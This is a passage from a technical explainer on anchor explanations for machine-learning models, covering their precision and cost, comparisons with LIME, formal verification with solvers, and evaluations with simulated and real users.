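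Linear classifiers add up a contribution from each word and predict "positive" if the total is above zero. Let *c* be the contribution of one copy of a word, *m* the number of copies in the text, *a* the number of those copies in the rule, and λ₀ a constant. Lopardo and colleagues show that the precision is approximately

Φ( mean ÷ standard deviation ), where

mean = λ₀ + ½ Σ *c*(*m* + *a*)

variance = ¼ Σ *c*²(*m* − *a*)

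The sums run over all distinct words in the text, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean and variance describe the model's total score for an altered text. Adding a positively contributing word to the rule raises the mean and lowers the variance, so the search adds the words with the largest positive contributions first.

Suppose "great" contributes 3, "friendly" contributes 2, twenty other words contribute 0.5 each, sixteen contribute −0.5 each, and λ₀ is −2.2. The formula gives these precisions:

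| Rule | Approximate precision |
|---|---|
| Empty rule | 0.71 |
| "friendly" | 0.86 |
| "great" | 0.94 |
| "great" and "friendly" | 0.99 |

At τ = 0.9 the anchor is "great", and at τ = 0.95 it is both words.

The proof gives only a weak guarantee for texts of ordinary length. Its upper bound on the formula's error is at least 7.15 divided by the square root of the number of different words. For 100 different words, this is about 0.7, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. A bound of 0.05 would require more than 20,000 different words. The experiments by Lopardo and colleagues are better evidence, because they showed a very good fit even for short texts.

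They also tested whether the result holds for neural networks, using the gradient of the output for each word in place of the linear weight. In networks of 3, 10 and 20 layers, the average overlap between the anchor and the words predicted from the gradient ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 across three sets of reviews. Someone with access to the gradient can therefore use it as a rough guide to the anchor.

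### How anchors differ from LIME on the same text

*Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (Lopardo and Garreau, 2022) shows that LIME and anchors often highlight different words. One of the paper's models rates a review as positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives weight to each of them and the most to "good". The anchor contains only "good", because that word is enough for a positive rating and the alternative requires two words. In another model, "good" counts strongly for a positive rating and "love" slightly against it. LIME shows both words, while the anchor again contains only "good".

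Lopardo and Garreau then measured how well each method finds the words that contribute most to a logistic regression's prediction. The results for anchors resembled those in *A Sea of Words*, with average overlaps between 0.22 and 0.67 on the same three sets of reviews, and LIME did better. This test favours LIME, which is designed to rank words by importance, while an anchor only has to be sufficient. Lopardo and Garreau acknowledge this difference.

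Their criticism about repeated words is harder to dismiss. LIME deletes all copies of a word together, so the number of copies doesn't affect the word's weight. Anchors could do the same, and changing the code is probably worthwhile for anyone explaining long texts.

### Covering parts of a picture

Anchors for images use superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, because a single pixel means little to a reader. A rule lists the superpixels that must stay visible. If one patch contains both a dog's ear and the grass behind it, no rule can separate the two, so Seldon recommends adjusting the program that divides the picture.

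Ribeiro and colleagues covered the remaining superpixels with parts of another picture. In their explanation of why Inception-V3, an image-classifying neural network, labelled a photograph "beagle", the anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. The altered pictures that the network still labelled "beagle" with more than 90 per cent confidence included dogs underwater, dogs in the sky and a dog's face on a human body.

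Ribeiro and colleagues call this distribution "quite unrealistic", but they conclude from it that legs and a plausible setting, which people would consider essential to a beagle, matter much less to the network. However, the precision was measured on collages and may be different for ordinary photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn against using these perturbations to compare explanations across images.

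Seldon's library can instead fill each hidden superpixel with its average colour. This keeps human bodies and fish out of the altered pictures, but a patch of lawn stays green. If the network partly relies on grass to recognize dogs, that green still hints at grass, and the anchor may leave the grass out. Running the search with both kinds of filling would show whether the background matters.

### Rules that are too long or contradict each other

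Ribeiro and colleagues say that anchors tend to be long for predictions near a decision boundary and for predictions of rare classes. Near a boundary, as in the example of the man whose anchor has nine predicates, they suggest that LIME may give more insight, though readers may still apply its weights too widely.

Rare classes have long anchors because the empty rule starts with a very low precision. If only 1 per cent of altered inputs receive the original prediction, the odds of keeping it start at 1 to 99. Reaching τ = 0.95 requires odds of 19 to 1, so the rule has to multiply the starting odds by 1,881. If 50 per cent of altered inputs receive the original prediction, a factor of 19 is enough. If each predicate multiplies the odds by five, the common prediction needs two predicates and the rare one needs five. A very common prediction may need none, which is why Seldon associates empty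 anchors with unbalanced data.

A lower τ would shorten these rules. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) varied this threshold for gradient boosted trees on six data sets. A higher threshold made the rules more reliable for the other inputs they covered but also increased the number of different rules. Fewer inputs then share an explanation, which makes it harder to learn anything general about the model from a set of anchors.

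Raising τ limits conflicts between anchors only when they share the same D, as they do for tabular data. For text, each review has its own D, made from altered copies of that review. One review may have the anchor "delicious" and another the anchor "rude", with opposite predictions. A third review that contains both words satisfies both rules, but neither search tested such a text, so even a threshold of 0.99 does not prevent the conflict. Testing the rules on real reviews would reveal the conflict.

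### Numbers, sentences and language models

Precision depends on whether two predictions count as the same, which is obvious for a label but not for a number. A model that values a house at $300,000 will rarely return exactly that figure for an altered house, so the user has to set a tolerance. An anchor for "within $5,000" will usually be longer than one for "within $50,000". Amoukou and Brunel's rules extend to regression models.

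For complex outputs, Ribeiro and colleagues explain one chosen property at a time. Their translation system had to choose the Portuguese word for "this" that matched the gender of the noun. The anchor for "Esta" consisted of the words "This", "is" and "question", because the Portuguese word for "question" is feminine. They left open how to explain a whole output. If a system attaches several labels to one input, a separate anchor for each may overwhelm the reader, while one anchor for the whole set may be long and hard to understand.

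The same limit applies to recent work on language models. Yu and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to label 2,100 film comments as positive or negative. The standard method gave anchors that averaged 4.3 words, with a coverage of 0.10. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the average coverage was 0.17 on a sentiment task and 0.50 on a set of news articles. These results show that anchors can explain a language model that chooses from a fixed list of labels, but they are not evidence about free text, where someone first has to decide which answers count as the same.

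Yu and colleagues also cite work that changes what a rule can contain. ConLUX (2024) replaces single words with concepts that people recognize, and ReX (2025) adds temporal information for models whose decisions depend on how an input changes over time.

### Setting and reporting the choices

1. Decide whether the question is what the model uses or what happens to realistic inputs. For the first, let features vary independently of the rule. For the second, keep the correlations in the data.
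2. Draw about 50 altered inputs, read them and run the model on them. Correct any impossible combinations that matter. If nearly all the inputs keep the original prediction, expect an empty anchor, and if almost none do, expect a long one.
3. Place bin edges where the model's predictions change, and check that the full rule reaches τ.
4. Choose τ according to the harm an exception would do. If 0.95 seems reasonable, also try 0.9 and 0.99 to see whether the rule changes.
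5. Repeat the search with another random seed and another plausible D. Read the exceptions to the final rule, and test its precision on fresh samples.
6. Report the rule with its precision, coverage, D, bin edges, τ, δ, beam width and software version.

The risk δ is easy to overlook. Yu and colleagues report a δ of 0.6, which under their definition of an anchor would require only 40 per cent confidence that a rule meets τ.

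For the refused loan, a full report could read: "If the credit score is 649 or lower, the model refuses the loan. This held for 1,940 of 2,000 altered applicants, and the rule covers 20 per cent of applicants. We copied all other features from random records in a validation set of 5,000 loans. The score bins had edges at 600, 649 and 700. We used τ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and a beam width of 10."

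## What an anchor costs to compute

The 2,000 altered applicants in that report stand for 2,000 model calls, and those calls only check the finished rule. Finding the rule takes more, because every sample for every candidate also needs a model call. The total cost is therefore

rounds × candidates per round × average samples per candidate × cost of one model call

For a 50-word review whose anchor has four words, a search that keeps one rule per round considers 50 + 49 + 48 + 47 = 194 candidates, while a beam search that keeps ten considers up to 50 + 490 + 480 + 470 = 1,490. If each candidate needs 20 samples on average, because most drop out early, the first search makes about 3,900 model calls and the second up to 29,800. With a small classifier that takes a millisecond per call, the first would take about 4 seconds and the second up to 30. With a language model that takes a tenth of a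 second per call, they would take about 6 minutes and up to 50 minutes, and a commercial provider would also charge for each call.

### Why precision near the threshold is expensive

The number of samples varies most when the search has to confirm that a rule meets the precision threshold τ. In the simplest form of the KL bound, a rule passes once

*n* × d(*p*, τ) ≥ ln(1/δ)

where *n* is the number of samples, *p* the observed share that keeps the prediction, and d the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is about 3. For τ = 0.95, this gives:

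| Observed share | Samples needed to confirm the rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 0.992 | about 106 |
| 0.98 | about 250 |
| 0.97 | about 610 |
| 0.96 | about 2,660 |
| 0.955 | about 11,000 |

When *p* is close to τ, the divergence is roughly (*p* − τ)² ÷ [2τ(1 − τ)], so it shrinks with the square of the gap. Halving the gap from 0.01 to 0.005 means that confirming a rule takes about four times as many samples. Rejecting a rule also takes more samples as the gap narrows. Four samples are enough to reject a rule with an observed share of 0.5, but a share of 0.94 takes about 3,000.

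These figures apply to a single test with a sample size fixed in advance. KL-LUCB, which ranks the candidates, rechecks its bounds after every few samples, and each check is another chance for random variation to produce a wrong result. It therefore replaces ln(1/δ) with the larger exploration term β. At β = 12.7, as in the earlier loan example, an observed share of 0.992 would need about 450 samples and a share of 0.96 about 11,300.

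Seldon's weaker test, with its margin of 0.05 below τ, cuts the number of samples needed for an observed share of 0.96 from 2,660 to about 120.

Yu and colleagues estimate that the average computation needed for a search is proportional to *k* × *n* log(*n*) × log(*n*/τ) × *T*, where *k* is the number of predicates in the anchor, *n* the number of features and *T* the computation needed for a model call. The formula shows how computation grows with the number of features, but it has no term for the gap between a rule's precision and the threshold τ, so it can't be used to predict when a search will stall near that threshold.

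### Measured running times

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues estimated that computing one anchor takes a few seconds to a few minutes. Later measurements mostly agree, though they vary widely with the model. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) ran the anchor search at τ = 0.95 on 13 data sets to explain predictions from single decision trees, random forests (which combine the votes of hundreds of trees) and LightGBM models (in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones). The ranges below span the averages for each data set.

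| Model | Seconds per anchor | Predicates per anchor | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.2–1.9 | 1.0–3.6 | 0.04–0.52 |
| Random forest | 4–36 | 1.6–4.8 | 0.03–0.61 |
| LightGBM | 1–45 | 1.6–142 | 0.01–0.11 |

The forests were slow even though their anchors were short. On data about kidney disease, an anchor for the random forest had 2.3 predicates on average and took 36 seconds, while one for LightGBM had 41 predicates and took 11 seconds, probably because each call to the forest took much longer. Yu and colleagues found a similar difference when they explained income predictions, which took 8.5 seconds for a random forest and 0.18 seconds for boosted trees.

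For LightGBM, the slowest searches produced the longest rules. On Taiwanese credit data, its anchors averaged 142 predicates and took 45 seconds, compared with 1.6 predicates and 5 seconds for the random forest. The LightGBM anchors had a coverage of only 0.01. Takemura and Inoue suggest that the precision requirement forced the search towards very specific rules. Their data preparation may also have contributed. The data set has only 23 columns, so many of them must have had several predicates for the search to choose from. On the largest data set, with almost 300,000 census records, the anchor search ran out of memory on a machine with 64 GB.

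Methods that avoid repeated model calls are faster. Takemura and Inoue's own method extracts rules from the trees and took less than a second per prediction, but its rules for random forests had an average precision as low as 0.71 on some data sets. *ReasonX* (2026) describes a tool that fits a single decision tree to imitate the model and then reads rules from that tree, so the rules are only as good as the imitation. In a comparison on 100 test inputs, the tool was 10 to 100 times faster than the anchor search, but its rules were longer on average, and it returned no rule when the imitation tree was not confident enough.

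Anchors take the most computation for language models. Yu and colleagues needed 513 seconds on average to compute an anchor for Llama 3 8B's rating of a film comment. At that rate, explaining all 2,100 of their comments one after another would take 12 days. Their setting of δ = 0.6 probably shortened the computation, because confirming a rule at δ = 0.05 takes nearly six times as many samples under the simplified bound.

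### Reusing earlier rules

The standard search starts from the empty rule every time, even if it has just explained a very similar input. MAnchors, which Yu and colleagues propose, stores an intermediate rule from each full search, with a precision of about 0.8, and uses it as a starting point for later searches. This rule is more general than the finished anchor, so it is more likely to be useful for another input.

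Suppose MAnchors has explained why a model rated "This is the best movie that I've ever seen" as positive, and stored the rule "best". The next text is "He was really nice today and helped me a lot". If the two texts are similar enough, MAnchors replaces each word in the rule with the closest word in the new text, here perhaps "nice". It measures closeness with a language model for words and numerical difference for tables. It then uses a small sample to remove predicates that contribute little, and continues the normal search from "nice" until the rule reaches τ. If no stored input is similar enough, it runs the full search and stores another intermediate rule.

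The search is faster because it skips the early rounds. For Llama, the average search time fell from 513 to 59 seconds, with 87 per cent fewer samples. For Gemma-2-2B, a smaller language model, the search ran 4.6 times faster on a sentiment task and 2.9 times faster on news articles. For the other models, which included random forests, boosted trees and an image classifier, it ran only 1.7 to 2.1 times faster.

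Precision hardly changed, because the final rule still has to pass the same test, but the rules became longer and narrower. For Llama, the average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 words and coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. For Gemma on the sentiment task, coverage fell by almost a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13. When a transferred word fits the new text poorly, the search never removes it and has to add more words to compensate. Requiring a closer match between texts reduces the loss of coverage, but then the method needs more full searches before it has enough stored rules to help.

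MAnchors is therefore useful for explaining thousands of similar inputs but not for explaining a single one. It also makes each explanation depend on which inputs were explained earlier, so the same applicant could receive a different rule on another day. An auditor who needs reproducible results should keep the set of stored rules unchanged or run the full search.

### What the search gives up

The anchor search does not try to guarantee the smallest set of features, so the hardness results described earlier do not account for these running times. With *d* features and a beam width of *B*, the search considers at most *B* × *d* candidates in each of at most *d* rounds, and the tolerance ε limits how long it spends on near-ties. The work therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of features, far more slowly than the number of possible rules.

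But the rule may be much longer than necessary. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) illustrates this with a model that, like the earlier paperwork model, only checks whether two of its features match. All candidates tie until the rule contains one of these two features, so the search may add every irrelevant feature first. With 50 features and ties broken at random, it would take 17 rounds on average to pick one of the two, and the rule would end up with 18 predicates instead of 2. Blanc and colleagues note that beam search also fails on similar examples.

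More sampling does not solve this problem. According to *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019), the NP^PP result holds at any threshold from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1, which covers practically every τ a user would choose. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* also considers an easier version, which only has to distinguish sets that reach the threshold from sets that miss it by some fixed margin. This lowers the complexity to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of problems that a fast randomized algorithm can solve with a small risk of error. With a margin, sampling can replace exact counting, just as Seldon's margin of 0.05 lets confirmation take little computation. Choosing among all possible sets remains hard, and the earlier result against approximating the smallest set holds even with the margin.

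### Why removing features one by one can fail

A more modest goal is to find a set of features that is precise enough and contains no smaller set that is also precise enough. This is easy for strictly sufficient explanations of a decision tree. An algorithm can start with all the features and keep removing any that the others don't need to guarantee the prediction, until none can be removed. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* proves that when the definition allows exceptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve even this goal unless P = NP.

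The paper gives an example with three yes-or-no features. In loan terms, the model approves everyone except applicants who meet exactly two of three conditions, and each condition is true half the time. An applicant who meets all three is approved. The full rule has a precision of 1, but any rule with one or two of the conditions has a precision of 0.5. The empty rule has a precision of 0.625, since the model approves five of the eight possible applicants. At τ = 0.625, removing any one condition from the full rule drops its precision below τ, so the procedure stops with all three, even though the empty rule meets the threshold.

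This cannot happen if the model is monotone, which here means that meeting another condition never turns an approval into a refusal. Many credit models should behave this way, and the paper shows that removing features one by one works for monotone decision trees. A fast algorithm can find even the smallest set if each branch of the tree shares only a few features with the rest of the tree. For other trees, the paper's experiments show that general-purpose logic solvers can handle practical cases despite the worst-case result.

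### Guarantees for most inputs

Blanc and colleagues avoid the hardness results by relaxing the algorithm's requirements. The algorithm may fail on a small share of inputs, and its rule only has to be short relative to the average for the model, not to the shortest rule for that input. The algorithm works with any model, but the proof assumes yes-or-no features that are independent and each true half the time.

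Their algorithm also adds one feature at a time, but it chooses the feature that, once fixed, makes the model's output least sensitive to random noise, rather than the one that raises precision most. In the example of the two matching features, if noise redraws each feature with a probability of 0.1, the output changes with a probability of 0.095. Fixing one of the two relevant features lowers this to 0.05, while fixing an irrelevant feature leaves it at 0.095. The algorithm can therefore identify a relevant feature in the first round, when all the precisions are still equal.

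The guarantee is much weaker in practice than it sounds. The proof's limit on the length of a rule includes the factor 1/(pq)⁹, where p is the share of exceptions allowed and q is the share of inputs on which the algorithm may fail. If both are 0.05, this factor is more than 10²³, so the theorem gives no useful limit for a table with 50 columns. Choosing features by noise may still work well, but Blanc and colleagues report no experiments that test this.

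### Changing the definition

Results from 2026 show that the difficulty depends on whether the explanation is for one prediction or for the model as a whole. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, compare the precision of a set of features for one input with its average precision over all inputs. The difference is visible in the model that refuses applicants who meet exactly two of three conditions:

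| Features fixed | Precision for the applicant who meets all three | Average precision over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing one more feature can lower the precision for a single applicant, but Bassan and colleagues prove that it never lowers the average precision across applicants, whatever the model. Removing features one by one therefore works for the average. This takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features and, when a fixed data set serves as the distribution, for any model that itself runs in polynomial time. If the features are also independent, a fast algorithm can find a set whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest. For a single prediction of a neural network or a collection of trees, no fast algorithm can guarantee such a factor unless P = NP, even when the data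 set contains only one record.

Solving the easier problem gives a set of features that usually determines the model's decisions. Such a set may interest a regulator, but it does not explain why the lender refused this applicant.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) know of one main positive result in the exact setting for explaining single predictions, a fast approximation for a relaxed version of the problem on linear models. They replace the rule with a short weighted formula that must match the model's output on the explained input. Finding the best such formula for a neural network is also NP^PP-hard, so they instead minimize the average squared difference between the formula and the model on altered inputs, which is easier. They prove that the error they originally wanted to minimize is at most (1 + e^(−σ))^*k* times this average, where *k* is the number of features in the formula and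 σ controls how closely the altered inputs resemble the original.

With five features and completely random alterations (σ = 0), the factor is 32, which makes the guarantee weak. At σ = 3 the factor is only about 1.3, but each feature changes in fewer than 5 per cent of the altered inputs, so the explanation is tested mostly on near-copies of the applicant.

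## Testing whether an anchor is sufficient and useful

An anchor is a claim about a model, and anyone who can run the model can check it. If the anchor says that the model refuses every applicant with a credit score of 649 or lower, one can ask how often this rule holds for altered applicants drawn from the perturbation distribution D, whether any possible applicant breaks it, and whether people who have read it predict the model better. These questions need separate tests, because a rule with a precision of 0.99 under D can still have exceptions, and even a rule without exceptions can fail to help readers predict the model.

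### Fresh samples and real records

The samples from the search tend to overstate the precision of the rule it returns, because the search keeps whichever candidate looks best. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true precision of 0.93, and the search draws 100 samples for each. There is almost an 80 per cent chance that at least one of them shows a precision of 0.97 or more. On fresh samples, the same rule would show a precision of about 0.93. If 1,940 of 2,000 fresh samples keep the prediction, as in the report on the refused loan, the true precision is at least 0.96, with a 5 per cent risk of error.

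Fresh samples from D do not show whether D resembles the applicants a lender will meet, so *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* defines two measures on real data. Sufficiency is the probability that a real input satisfying the rule receives the same prediction, which is precision with real data in place of D. Consistency is the same probability, but calculated only over inputs for which the method returned that exact rule. Suppose the search returns "income is high" for 100 approved applicants. Another 900 high-income applicants received other rules, and the model refused 90 of them. The rule's consistency is 1, but its sufficiency is 0.91.

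In the paper's example from the adult income data, the model predicted that a man earned $50,000 or less. With a precision threshold of τ = 0.5, 7,438 test records satisfied his anchor, and the model made the same prediction for 95 per cent of them. With τ = 0.95, the anchor was longer and that share rose to 98 per cent, but coverage fell by more than three quarters, to 1,690 records.

Averages of these measures over many rules are harder to interpret. In a test on film reviews, anchors had an estimated sufficiency of 0.61, compared with 0.71 for highlighting the word with the largest weight in the model and 0.48 for always highlighting the first word. But the estimate is zero for any rule that no other review in the sample satisfies, so highlighting every word scored zero, although a complete review is always sufficient for its own prediction. Anyone testing a single rule should therefore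 count the records that satisfy it. With fewer than 59 such records, even perfect agreement cannot confirm τ = 0.95 at a risk of 5 per cent.

The results also depend on the population tested. The same paper split the income data into two populations with different mixes of high and low earners and compared four explanation methods. Anchors had the highest consistency in one population, and SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, had the highest in the other. A lender should therefore repeat the test if its mix of applicants changes.

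### Rules without exceptions

A strictly sufficient explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the same prediction for every possible input sharing them. Sampling can disprove strict sufficiency by finding one exception, but it can't prove it without covering every such input. Proof usually requires a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or shows that none exist. The solver needs the whole model written as constraints, so someone who can only query the model can't use this test.

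Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, show how to test whether a rule is strictly sufficient for a prediction made by boosted trees. They turn each path through a tree into a constraint: if an input meets the conditions along the path, the tree contributes the score at the end of that path. Further constraints add up the scores for each class and make the class with the highest total the prediction. To test a rule, they fix its features and use a solver to search for a counterexample, which is an input that gets a different prediction. If the solver proves that there is none, the rule is strictly sufficient.

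The same check makes it possible to use the deletion algorithm on boosted trees. As with decision trees, the algorithm starts with all the feature values and removes them one at a time. After each removal, the solver checks whether the prediction can now change. If it can, the algorithm puts the value back.

The loan model approves applicants who have a high income and meet at least one of three other conditions: no past default, home ownership or long employment. The applicant meets all four conditions, and the algorithm tries to remove each one from the anchor. It keeps "income is high" because the model could refuse her without it. It removes "no past default" because owning a home is still enough alongside the income, and then "owns a home" because her long employment is enough. It keeps "long employment" because only the income would remain without it, and the model refuses high earners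 who meet none of the other three conditions. The algorithm therefore returns "income is high and long employment". If it had tested the predicates in a different order, it could have returned one of the other two pairs.

The algorithm makes one solver call per feature and guarantees that no predicate in the result is redundant. It doesn't guarantee the shortest rule, which takes more work to find. On a German credit data set with 21 features, repairing an anchor by deletion took 8 seconds on average and gave rules with about nine predicates, while finding the shortest rule took 63 seconds and gave about six.

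### A rule for a viper that covers a toad

Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny model that sorts animals into seven classes, using one tree per class and one condition per tree. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and the anchor was "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same data set satisfies all four conditions, but the model classified it as an amphibian. Two of the four predicates do no work, since the model ignores hair and teeth. (The paper prints the condition on teeth in two opposite ways, which makes no difference to the model.)

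The deletion algorithm instead gives "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail". This rule is sufficient because "reptile" scores highest whether or not the animal is venomous. With these values, "reptile" scores 0.0290 for a venomous animal and −0.0445 for a non-venomous one, while no other class scores above −0.0537. Replacing "a tail" with "venomous" would give another strictly sufficient rule, because an animal without a tail scores only 0.0079 as an amphibian.

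Ignatiev and colleagues then trained larger models, with 50 trees per class, on five data sets. They computed an anchor for every distinct record and used the solver to look for a counterexample. They also used deletion to turn each anchor into a strictly sufficient rule, removing features outside the anchor first to keep as much of the anchor as possible.

| Data set | Anchors with a counterexample | Average predicates, anchor | Average predicates, strictly sufficient rule |
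|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

The Lending Club data are the exception, probably because the credit score alone determines many of the predictions. On the other four data sets, LIME's lists of features had counterexamples less often than anchors did. But Ignatiev and colleagues had LIME list as many features as a strictly sufficient explanation contained, so its lists were usually longer than the anchors and therefore less likely to have counterexamples.

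### Counting the exceptions

A search for counterexamples doesn't distinguish a rule with one exception from a rule with a million. To measure how common exceptions are, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, calculated the fraction of possible inputs satisfying the rule that receive the original prediction. In logic, "model counting" means counting the solutions of a formula.

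They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all −1 or 1, because a logical formula can represent such a network exactly. The formula for the income data had about 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. Exact counting was infeasible at that size, so they used a program that estimates the count. For each of three data sets, they computed anchors for 300 inputs at τ = 0.95. The average precision from the anchor search was about 0.99. The precision calculated from the counts was much lower, and the table shows the average difference.

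| Data set | All possible inputs | Inputs near the original |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult income | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The second column includes only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features outside the rule. Even for these inputs, the average precision on the income data was about 0.8.

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that the search's estimates are "unrealistically high" for several data sets. But their count gives every combination of features equal weight, while the anchor search copies the features outside the rule from real records. If each feature the animal model uses were true half the time, only 9 per cent of the animals satisfying the pit viper's anchor would count as reptiles. Most of the others would have feathers, six legs or no backbone, and many would have all three. The gaps between their count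 and the search's estimates are good evidence that precision depends heavily on D, but they do not show that the estimates were wrong under the search's own D.

### High probability is not certainty

Defenders of anchors can reply to both papers that the definition by Ribeiro and colleagues requires only a high probability under D, not certainty. A threshold of τ = 0.95 explicitly allows for exceptions.

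The loan model illustrates this reply. The rule "Income is high" fails only for applicants who lack all three other conditions. If each of those conditions is true 80 per cent of the time in D, the rule has a precision of 0.992. A solver still finds a counterexample, a high earner with a past default, a rented home and a new job, and counting all combinations equally gives a precision of only 0.875. The rule satisfies the definition of an anchor, yet Ignatiev and colleagues would list it among the anchors with a counterexample. Narodytska and colleagues would record a gap of 0.117, close to their average for the Lending Club data.

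The reply is sound for averages but weaker for particular groups. Suppose a lender receives applications from recent graduates with high incomes. None of them owns a home or has held a job for long, and a fifth have defaulted before. The model refuses that fifth, so "income is high" is right for only 80 per cent of the graduates, although its precision under D is 0.992. An auditor looking for harsh treatment of a small group would want a counterexample. A solver can find one directly, while sampling from D would produce one about once in every 125 draws.

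Solvers become slow for large networks, and recent verification work partly avoids this by guaranteeing a different property. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method for neural networks. The user names a dangerous mistake, such as taking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. ViTaX ranks the pixels by how strongly they could push the network towards that mistake, then looks for the largest group of top-ranked pixels that can all change by a small amount ε without causing it. To check a group, the solver computes bounds on each class's score over the allowed changes. The group passes if the lower bound for "stop" is above the upper bound for "60 km/h". The search halves the range of possible group sizes at each step, so an image of 784 pixels takes about 10 solver calls, compared with 784 for deletion.

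ViTaX lets the selected pixels change slightly and fixes the others, which is the reverse of what an anchor does with the features in its rule. Its guarantee therefore doesn't show that the selected pixels are enough for the prediction. The guarantee also covers only the mistake that the user named, so the same changes might still turn the stop sign into a "no passing" sign. Wang and colleagues report more than 30 per cent higher fidelity than existing methods, and their comparison included anchors. Because the two kinds of explanation are claims about different things, this result is little evidence of whether anchors are sufficient.

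### Averages that hide a range

Precision is an average over everyone who satisfies a rule, so a rule can qualify as an anchor even if it always fails in part of its range. In the earlier example of a badly placed bin edge, "score of 660 or lower" is always wrong for scores from 650 to 660, because the model's cut-off is 649. The rule would still be an anchor at τ = 0.95 if 96 per cent of the altered applicants it covers had scores of 649 or lower.

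Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, criticize this kind of averaging. Their rules must reach the required probability at every value in the range, so the range in this example would have to end at 649. Amoukou and Brunel estimate these probabilities from real data with a random forest instead of drawing altered inputs. But their method still averages over the features outside the rule, so it would accept "income is high" for the graduates.

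One comparison tested anchors against rules from a new method based on a random forest, using random forest predictions on three data sets. Both were accurate on unseen records, at 0.92 to 0.96 for anchors and 0.95 to 0.97 for the new rules. The new rules covered a larger share of records, with 0.30 against 0.23 on the COMPAS data and 0.41 against 0.31 on health survey data, but only 0.76 against 0.74 on data about employees leaving their jobs. The methods differed most in their longest rules. Some anchors had 11, 16 or 21 predicates, depending on the data set, while the new rules never had more than nine. A method based on a random forest is well suited to explaining one, so the advantage may be smaller for other models.

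### Different rules from repeated runs

An applicant who asks for an explanation twice would expect the same answer. Amoukou and Brunel tested whether explanations are this stable by making 50 copies of each of 100 records per data set, with changes too small to affect the prediction. The anchor search returned an average of 10 different rules per record on the COMPAS data, 7 on the health data and 14 on the employee data. Their own method returned an average of 1.1 to 1.5.

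Much of this variation came from the anchor search itself. On the COMPAS data, running the search repeatedly on an unaltered record still gave an average of 7 different rules. The number varied widely between records, so some records probably have one stable anchor and others have dozens.

A prediction can have several equally good anchors, as the approved loan does at τ = 0.95, so different rules are not necessarily wrong. Amoukou and Brunel suggest counting how often each feature appears across all the sufficient explanations of a prediction. In the loan example, income appears in all three anchors and scores 1, while each of the other features scores 1/3. This shows that the approval depends on a high income and that the other three conditions can replace one another. Running the standard anchor search with 20 different random seeds and counting the predicates could approximate these scores.

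### Simulated users

None of these tests shows whether anchors help anyone understand a model. Ribeiro and colleagues first simulated users who applied each rule mechanically. They computed anchors for the records in a validation set and applied each anchor to the test records that satisfied it, using three data sets and three kinds of model.

The anchors were right for 93.4 to 99.7 per cent of the test records they covered. A simulated user who applied LIME's weights to every record was right for 65.7 to 81.0 per cent. For boosted trees on the income data, the anchors were right 96.2 per cent of the time, but Ignatiev and colleagues found counterexamples to 80.5 per cent of the anchors for a similar model on the same data. Although the models were not identical, the results suggest that most anchors have exceptions and that real people are seldom among them.

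On average, a single anchor covered only 1.1 to 28.6 per cent of the test records. Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a user who applied LIME only when its formula gave a confident prediction. They used the test set to choose a confidence level at which LIME matched the precision of anchors, which a real user could not do. This version of LIME covered more records than anchors in five of the nine comparisons and fewer in the other four. Choosing anchors that complement each other increased coverage much more. In one case, ten anchors together covered about half of the records.

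### The study of 26 students

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the model's output for ten new records. They did this again after seeing one explanation, and again after seeing a second. Each student used anchors for one data set and LIME for the other. The students also predicted how a system would answer questions about two photographs. They could answer "I don't know" and were asked to predict only if they were very confident.

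After one anchor, the students' predictions were right 93 to 100 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 to 98.1 per cent after one LIME explanation and 54.8 to 83.1 per cent with none. But these figures leave out every "I don't know", and students with anchors gave that answer much more often. Multiplying the share of correct predictions by the share of questions answered gives approximate results for every 100 questions:

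| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 44 right, 36 wrong | 61 right, 28 wrong | 43 right, 0 wrong |
| Recidivism | 53 right, 11 wrong | 54 right, 1 wrong | 24 right, 1 wrong |
| First photograph | 24 right, 15 wrong | 41 right, 30 wrong | 30 right, 2 wrong |
| Second photograph | 21 right, 10 wrong | 41 right, 13 wrong | 27 right, 0 wrong |

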